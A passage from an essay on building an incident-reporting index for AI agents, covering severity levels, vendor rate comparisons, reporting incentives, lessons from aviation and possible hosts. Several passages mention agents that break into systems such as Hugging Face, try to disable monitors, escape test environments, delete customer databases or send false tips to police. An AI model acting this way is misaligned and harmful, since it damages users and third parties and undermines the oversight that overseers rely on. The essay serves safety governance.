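Perset and colleagues propose five levels of severity: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. The level depends on whether harm occurred and how bad it was or could have been. An agent nearly wiping a hospital's records is a serious hazard, which ranks below an ordinary incident such as an agent emailing the wrong client.

Dixon and Frase instead list seven factors:

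- whether those affected can recover fully
- how acute the harm was
- whether it fell disproportionately on some people
- how many people it affected
- how long it lasted
- whether people could challenge or opt out of the system's output
- how often the harm occurred

They don't combine these into a scale, because people and governments may judge the same harm differently. That objection is fair, but without a scale, users can't distinguish a misplaced file from a lost database. A simple scale could rate each incident by its worst confirmed effect.

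| Level | Worst effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: None | No harm | A maintainer rejects an agent's malicious code |
| 1: Minor | Those affected can undo it quickly and cheaply | An agent moves a team's files to the wrong folder |
| 2: Moderate | Confidential data exposed, or substantial work needed to recover | An agent sends one customer's files to two others |
| 3: Serious | Irreversible loss of important data or money, or serious harm to health or rights | An agent permanently deletes a clinic's medical records |
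| 4: Extreme | Death, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | An agent disables a hospital's ventilators and a patient dies |

Each record should have one level for the actual harm and another for the harm that could plausibly have followed. Based on Hugging Face's early account, the July break-in would have an actual level of 2, because the agents accessed internal data and credentials. Its potential level would be at least 3, because tampering with models Hugging Face distributes could have harmed many of its users. The UK AI Security Institute's case would have an actual level of 0 and a potential level of 2 or 3.

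The potential level is easier to exaggerate or play down, so the record should name who assigned it and give a short reason. Frequency should not affect either level. A minor fault that occurs 10,000 times can matter more than one serious loss, but the number of linked records already shows how often it occurs, so raising its severity as well would count frequency twice.

### Why incident counts mislead

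Suppose two vendors sell similar agents. Vendor A reports 12 incidents in a year and Vendor B reports three. The table shows why a customer could be wrong to choose Vendor B based on these numbers alone. All the figures are invented.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 12 | 3 |
| Sessions | 40 million | 2 million |
| Reported incidents per million sessions | 0.3 | 1.5 |
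| Share of incidents that the vendor reports | 90% | 30% |
| Estimated true number of incidents | 13.3 | 10 |
| Estimated true incidents per million sessions | 0.33 | 5 |

Vendor A has four times as many reported incidents, but Vendor B's reported rate is five times as high. Dividing each reported rate by the share of incidents reported gives an estimated true rate of about 0.33 for Vendor A (0.3 ÷ 0.9) and 5 for Vendor B (1.5 ÷ 0.3), so Vendor B's estimated true rate is 15 times as high.

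The order could also reverse if the vendors report different shares of their incidents. If Vendor A reported 10% of its incidents and Vendor B reported 90%, A's true rate would be 3 per million and B's about 1.7. Usage figures alone are not enough to compare vendors that search for and disclose incidents differently.

The kind of work also affects the comparison. Suppose that in 38 million of Vendor A's sessions the agent only looked up calendar entries, and that all 12 incidents occurred in the other two million, in which it edited code. Vendor A's reported rate for coding would be 6 per million sessions. If Vendor B's agent only edited code, Vendor B's reported rate for the same kind of work would be lower, at 1.5 per million.

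Small incident counts add further uncertainty. Even if Vendor B reported every incident, three incidents in two million sessions would be consistent with an underlying rate of about 0.3 to 4.4 per million sessions (95% confidence interval, assuming independent incidents). If one faulty update caused all three, a customer could infer even less about next year from these figures.

A session is also a poor unit unless every vendor defines it the same way. One vendor might count a day of coding as one session, while another starts a new session after every pause. Completed tasks would be a better unit for some products, and hours of operation would be better for agents that run continuously. For specific risks, the best denominator may be the number of relevant actions, as in unauthorised payments per million payments.

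The share of incidents that a vendor reports is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of incidents. One approach is to compare the vendor's reports with incidents that others found independently. If customers and researchers found ten incidents and the vendor had already reported three of them, its reporting share might be about 30%. That estimate would probably be too high, because outsiders and vendors both tend to notice the most obvious failures. An auditor could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of sessions, although privacy terms may limit access and rare incidents would require a very large sample.

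Before it compares products, an index would need the following from each vendor:

- tasks and hours of operation for each product version and month, using common definitions
- consequential actions by type, including payments, deletions and messages to outsiders
- the share of that work done with approval turned on, and with each main type of permission
- the number of sessions that the vendor searched for incidents, and how it searched them
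- an estimate of its reporting share that someone outside the company has checked

A vendor may consider some usage figures commercially sensitive, since they show how many people use the product and for what. It could submit the exact figures as restricted data and let the index publish only rates, with their uncertainty. If the vendor refuses to supply any usage figures, the index can still list its incidents but should leave its product out of any ranking.

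## Who would report to an incident index, and who should run it?

An incident index would depend on reports from companies that have good reasons to keep quiet. A vendor that admits a failure may help a customer sue it or a rival win business. The law requires companies to report some incidents, but mostly those involving serious harm, so whoever runs the index would have to persuade them to volunteer the rest. Aviation has managed this for about 50 years by keeping the people who collect reports separate from the people who impose penalties. The same arrangement would suit AI agents, but anonymity is harder to offer because so few companies build the leading models.

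### Why firms hold back

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examines reporting in nine US industries, lists legal uncertainty and fear of liability among the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting. In an SC Media commentary, the co-founders of AIUC, which sells insurance and certification for AI agents, write that firms also don't want to reveal sensitive information. An index could partly address each of these concerns.

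| Reason to hold back | What the index could offer | What the offer should not cover |
|---|---|---|
| A court or regulator could use the report against the company | Legal protection for the report itself | The agent's logs, or the duty to tell those affected |
| Bad publicity | A confidential report and an anonymised public summary | Serious harm, or incidents that are already public |
| The report contains customers' secrets | Restricted fields and redaction | An affected customer's access to its own records |
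| The report could teach attackers | Publication after the repair, with a final date | Immediate notice to whoever must make the repair |

Only legislation can reliably keep a report out of court. A private host can promise confidentiality, but a judge could still order it to hand over its files. Legal protection might encourage many more reports. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, though survey answers don't always predict behavior.

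The protection should cover the report but not the facts in it. If a vendor's agent deletes a shop's database, the shop should still be able to obtain the agent's log and use it in court. Otherwise, a vendor could report every incident to keep the evidence out of court. Wei and Heim also warn that firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. A legislature could discourage this by protecting a report only if the firm has preserved the relevant logs.

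Customers may be barred from reporting by confidentiality agreements. Manufacturers in other industries have used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. An agent vendor might similarly require a customer to promise silence in exchange for compensation, so contracts and settlements should allow reports to the index.

### How aviation separates learning from punishment

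The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation, but NASA runs the country's best-known system for voluntary safety reports, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA handed the system to NASA, which has no power to penalise airlines or pilots. Its contributors include pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and maintenance technicians, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024). They can report hazards as well as unsafe events.

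A pilot who descends to the wrong altitude and notices in time can report it to NASA, which removes details that would identify the people involved. With certain exceptions, the FAA can't use the report to punish anyone. NASA looks for hazards across the reports and warns the industry about them. It has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has found information in them that other sources lacked.

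A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It uses flight recorders and other evidence to find their causes, then recommends changes, but it can't force anyone to adopt them. Wei and Heim explain that companies cooperate partly because taking part gives them access to information about the accident.

This division reflects a conflict that Wei and Heim found in many industries. Systems designed for learning depend on people admitting mistakes, which they may be punished for under systems designed for accountability. Few systems serve both purposes well. A regulator may also be reluctant to invite reports that make its own work look bad.

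An index needs industry support as well as a neutral host. The US railway regulator copied the ASRS and also asked NASA to run its version, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. The count doesn't show how much rail traffic those companies carried, but the scheme lacked the support that the FAA had built for the ASRS by involving airlines and others early in its design.

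### Would the aviation model work for agents?

The separation between learning and punishment would transfer well to AI agents. An engineer who sees an agent try to disable a monitor is more likely to report it to a body that can't fine the company. Reports of near misses are the easiest to protect, because nobody suffered a loss that a court needs to put right.

Anonymity is much harder. A report of a descent to the wrong altitude could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but a report about an unreleased model breaking out of a hacking test might fit only one or two developers. Removing the company's name would do little to hide its identity if the report still gave the month and the name of the test.

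To be useful, an index of agent incidents also has to publish the model and its version, which usually identify the developer, so it can't offer most developers anonymity. But it could keep deployers anonymous, because thousands of companies may use the same model. For example, a record could include the version of a coding agent that deleted a company's files but identify the company only as a mid-sized retailer.

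The host could publish combined figures for developers' near misses, but if only two developers contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. To avoid this, the host could wait until enough developers have contributed, or publish the technical lesson without any figures.

Individual reporters would need a different kind of protection too. Pilots value protection from the FAA because it can suspend their licences. Engineers at AI companies have no equivalent licence and are more likely to worry about losing their jobs. To protect them, the index would have to hide their identities from their employers, and the law would have to forbid retaliation. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, but Wei and Heim describe unions as virtually non-existent in the AI industry.

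Competition may further discourage developers from sharing. Wei and Heim note that AI developers have been reluctant to disclose technical details that others might need to learn from an incident. A close relationship with the host might make developers more willing to share, but it could also lead the host to protect the industry it is supposed to study.

Agent failures also appear in more places than aviation failures do, so pesticides may be a better comparison. Pesticides can harm farm workers and consumers far from the manufacturer, and doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and several government agencies all collect information about the injuries. A faulty agent could similarly cause trouble at a clinic, a shop and a school, none of which would know about the others' problems. The index would need to collect reports from all of them.

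### How much reporting should be compulsory?

One option is to require reports only of serious harm, as the EU AI Act does. This keeps the number of reports manageable, but authorities may learn about a dangerous fault only after it has hurt someone.

Others want compulsory reporting of all incidents and near misses. Sidhu and colleagues attribute this position to Dixon and Frase's later work, and note the argument that individually trivial harms can add up to severe harm. Near misses also provide far more material to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

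The volume of near-miss reports is also the main objection to collecting them. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, an authority that received 1,000 reports of harm could also receive 300,000 reports of near misses.

In 2024, Dixon and Frase proposed a hybrid system in which companies would have to report certain incidents, companies and their staff could volunteer others, and members of the public could report harm they had experienced or seen. Government would set common minimum requirements so that agencies in different sectors collected comparable data. Dixon and Frase left for further work the question of which incidents companies would have to report.

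Their evidence shows why voluntary reports alone are inadequate. New York's compulsory reporting system for hospitals recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system received only 176 reports from the state. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of compulsion, because the voluntary system covered only events involving death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, while New York's total may have included milder ones. Even so, the different definitions are unlikely to explain all of a gap of more than 60 to one.

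Compulsory reporting can also make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite research showing that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. But companies exploited gaps in these laws. In states that exempted thefts of encrypted data, companies did not report such thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap.

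A reporting law for agents could easily contain a similar gap. If it exempted actions that the user had authorised, a vendor might argue that giving an agent access to a database authorised the agent to delete it. The law would need to define authorisation by the task the agent was given, as well as by the account's permissions.

A sensible rule would require companies to report serious harm and any unauthorised entry into someone else's system. Such entry should be reported because the victim may not notice it, as the Medicare breach showed. Reporting other near misses could remain voluntary and carry legal protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests matching the amount of supporting paperwork to the severity of the incident, which would also help small companies.

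### Reports from outsiders, insurers and agents

Customers and affected outsiders often notice damage that the vendor can't see. But Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to help people with limited technical knowledge report AI incidents. A dentist whose agent has deleted her emails won't know the harness version. The form should let her describe what happened in ordinary language and enter a conversation number, and the host could ask the vendor for the rest.

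A person who has never used the agent may not know whose it was. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes growing agreement on giving agents their own identity credentials. A website owner could use such a credential to find out whom to contact. But compliance with rules for identifying agents is uneven, and an agent that has escaped its test environment may not present its credential.

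Insurers are another possible source, because a company that wants compensation has to describe its loss. The AIUC founders cite CyberAcuView, through which insurers pool data on cyber risks. Claims could show which safeguards repeatedly fail, but they would cover only insured customers and losses large enough to claim. AIUC would benefit commercially if insurers became central to agent safety.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that agents be able to collect information and file reports themselves. An agent that received a malicious instruction from another company's agent could send a copy to the index within seconds. Such reports could reveal effects that neither the developer nor the deployer monitors. But attackers could use agents to submit thousands of false reports, so the proposal includes filters to find useful reports. The host should treat an agent's report as a lead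 for a person to check, particularly when the agent describes its own behaviour.

### What the largest developers already share

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already runs a private exchange. All its members signed an agreement in March 2025, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page describes. Sharing is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

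- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including weapons development, advanced hacking and model autonomy

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. This gives the Forum an advantage over a new index, which would have to build trust from nothing. But in late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that details of how the agreement worked in practice were unclear, and it found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared incident data with industry partners.

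Many agent incidents fall outside the agreement. The break-in at Hugging Face could fit under advanced hacking or autonomy. Replit's deletion of a customer's database and Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police probably wouldn't fit any category, because neither involved an attack on a model or a capability for large-scale harm. The affected customer and the police also wouldn't be part of an exchange between developers.

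The Forum doesn't handle compulsory incident reports, according to slides from a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The slides distinguish sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from reporting, which usually means a formal notice from a company to an authority. They warn against rules under which sharing information would accidentally trigger a duty to report. The concern is fair, because a developer might delay warning a rival about a new attack while its lawyers decided whether the warning counted as a legal notice. The argument also suits companies that would prefer to keep their discussions private.

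In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing. It also describes informal briefings in which a developer tells a government about a new capability or threat. Such briefings can be quick and frank, but the developer chooses what to disclose and the public gets no record.

### Four possible hosts

| Host | Access to information | Independence | Speed |
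|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Can compel reports if the law allows it | Independent of vendors, but exposed to political pressure | May need new legislation before it can offer full protection |
| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Good access to its members' technical information, little to customers' | Weak, because its members would be reporting on themselves | Already has channels between developers |
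| Independent non-profit | Relies on public sources and volunteers | Strong if no vendor controls its funding | Can start quickly, but may lack staff |
| International body | Depends on national authorities and companies | Less dependent on any one government | Slow, because countries must agree |

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary national reporting hub, probably run by NIST. Because NIST does not regulate AI companies, it could collect their incident reports much as NASA does in aviation. But the hub would need legislation to keep reports out of court, and political changes could affect NIST's budget or priorities. Adding another agency that takes reports could also make reporting more confusing. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 cyber incident reporting requirements across 22 US federal agencies, some of which duplicate one another.

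A non-profit could start sooner. The AI Incident Database already has editors, software and a public archive and, by its own account, has contributed to new incident standards at two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO. But it would still need vendors' cooperation to get activity logs and exact versions, and Wei and Heim found that independent databases lacked support from industry and government. Eight of the nine industries they examined also had other reporting systems.

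An international host would suit incidents where a developer in one country harms people in another. The Singapore Consensus describes sharing incident reports as in the interest of both countries and companies, and compares it to competing aircraft manufacturers pooling accident data. Its contributors included people from American and Chinese developers, which suggests that the idea has support in rival countries. But they took part as individuals, and the paper covers research priorities, so it doesn't commit any company or government to share a report. Governments may be especially reluctant to share details of an agent that entered a military or intelligence system.

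Casper and Mindermann also point out that developers use their most capable models internally before release, without outside oversight. An index that covered only products on sale, whoever hosted it, would miss the training and testing incidents that dominate recent disclosures. The Consensus suggests research into secure systems that would let outside authorities know more about internal use. Until such systems exist, the index would depend on reports from developers' staff and on what developers choose to reveal.

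No single host does well on all three of access, independence and speed, so dividing the work makes sense. An independent non-profit could run the public index, and a non-regulatory agency such as NIST could receive confidential reports under legal protection. Regulators would continue to receive compulsory reports and would pass the incident number and non-confidential fields to the index. The Frontier Model Forum could keep exchanging attack techniques that are too dangerous to publish.

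Dixon and Frase also recommend an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. It would need a legal right to see logs and interview staff, because developers have so far set the terms on which outsiders examine their incidents. Like the NTSB, it could publish its findings without deciding who is liable.

For example, the fictional company whose agent made a storage folder public could send NIST a short report that afternoon. NIST would give the incident a number and ask the vendor for the exact version. If the vendor found the same fault in 30 other accounts, it would warn those customers immediately. The non-profit would then publish the product, version, permissions and remedy without naming the company. If the law required a separate report to a data protection authority, the authority would use the same incident number.

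The non-profit could begin with public cases and reports from deployers, because neither requires a new law. Large customers could help by requiring agent vendors to report incidents in their contracts. A hospital group or bank that spends millions on agents has more influence over a vendor than a voluntary index does. It could also insist on the right to report incidents itself if the vendor doesn't.
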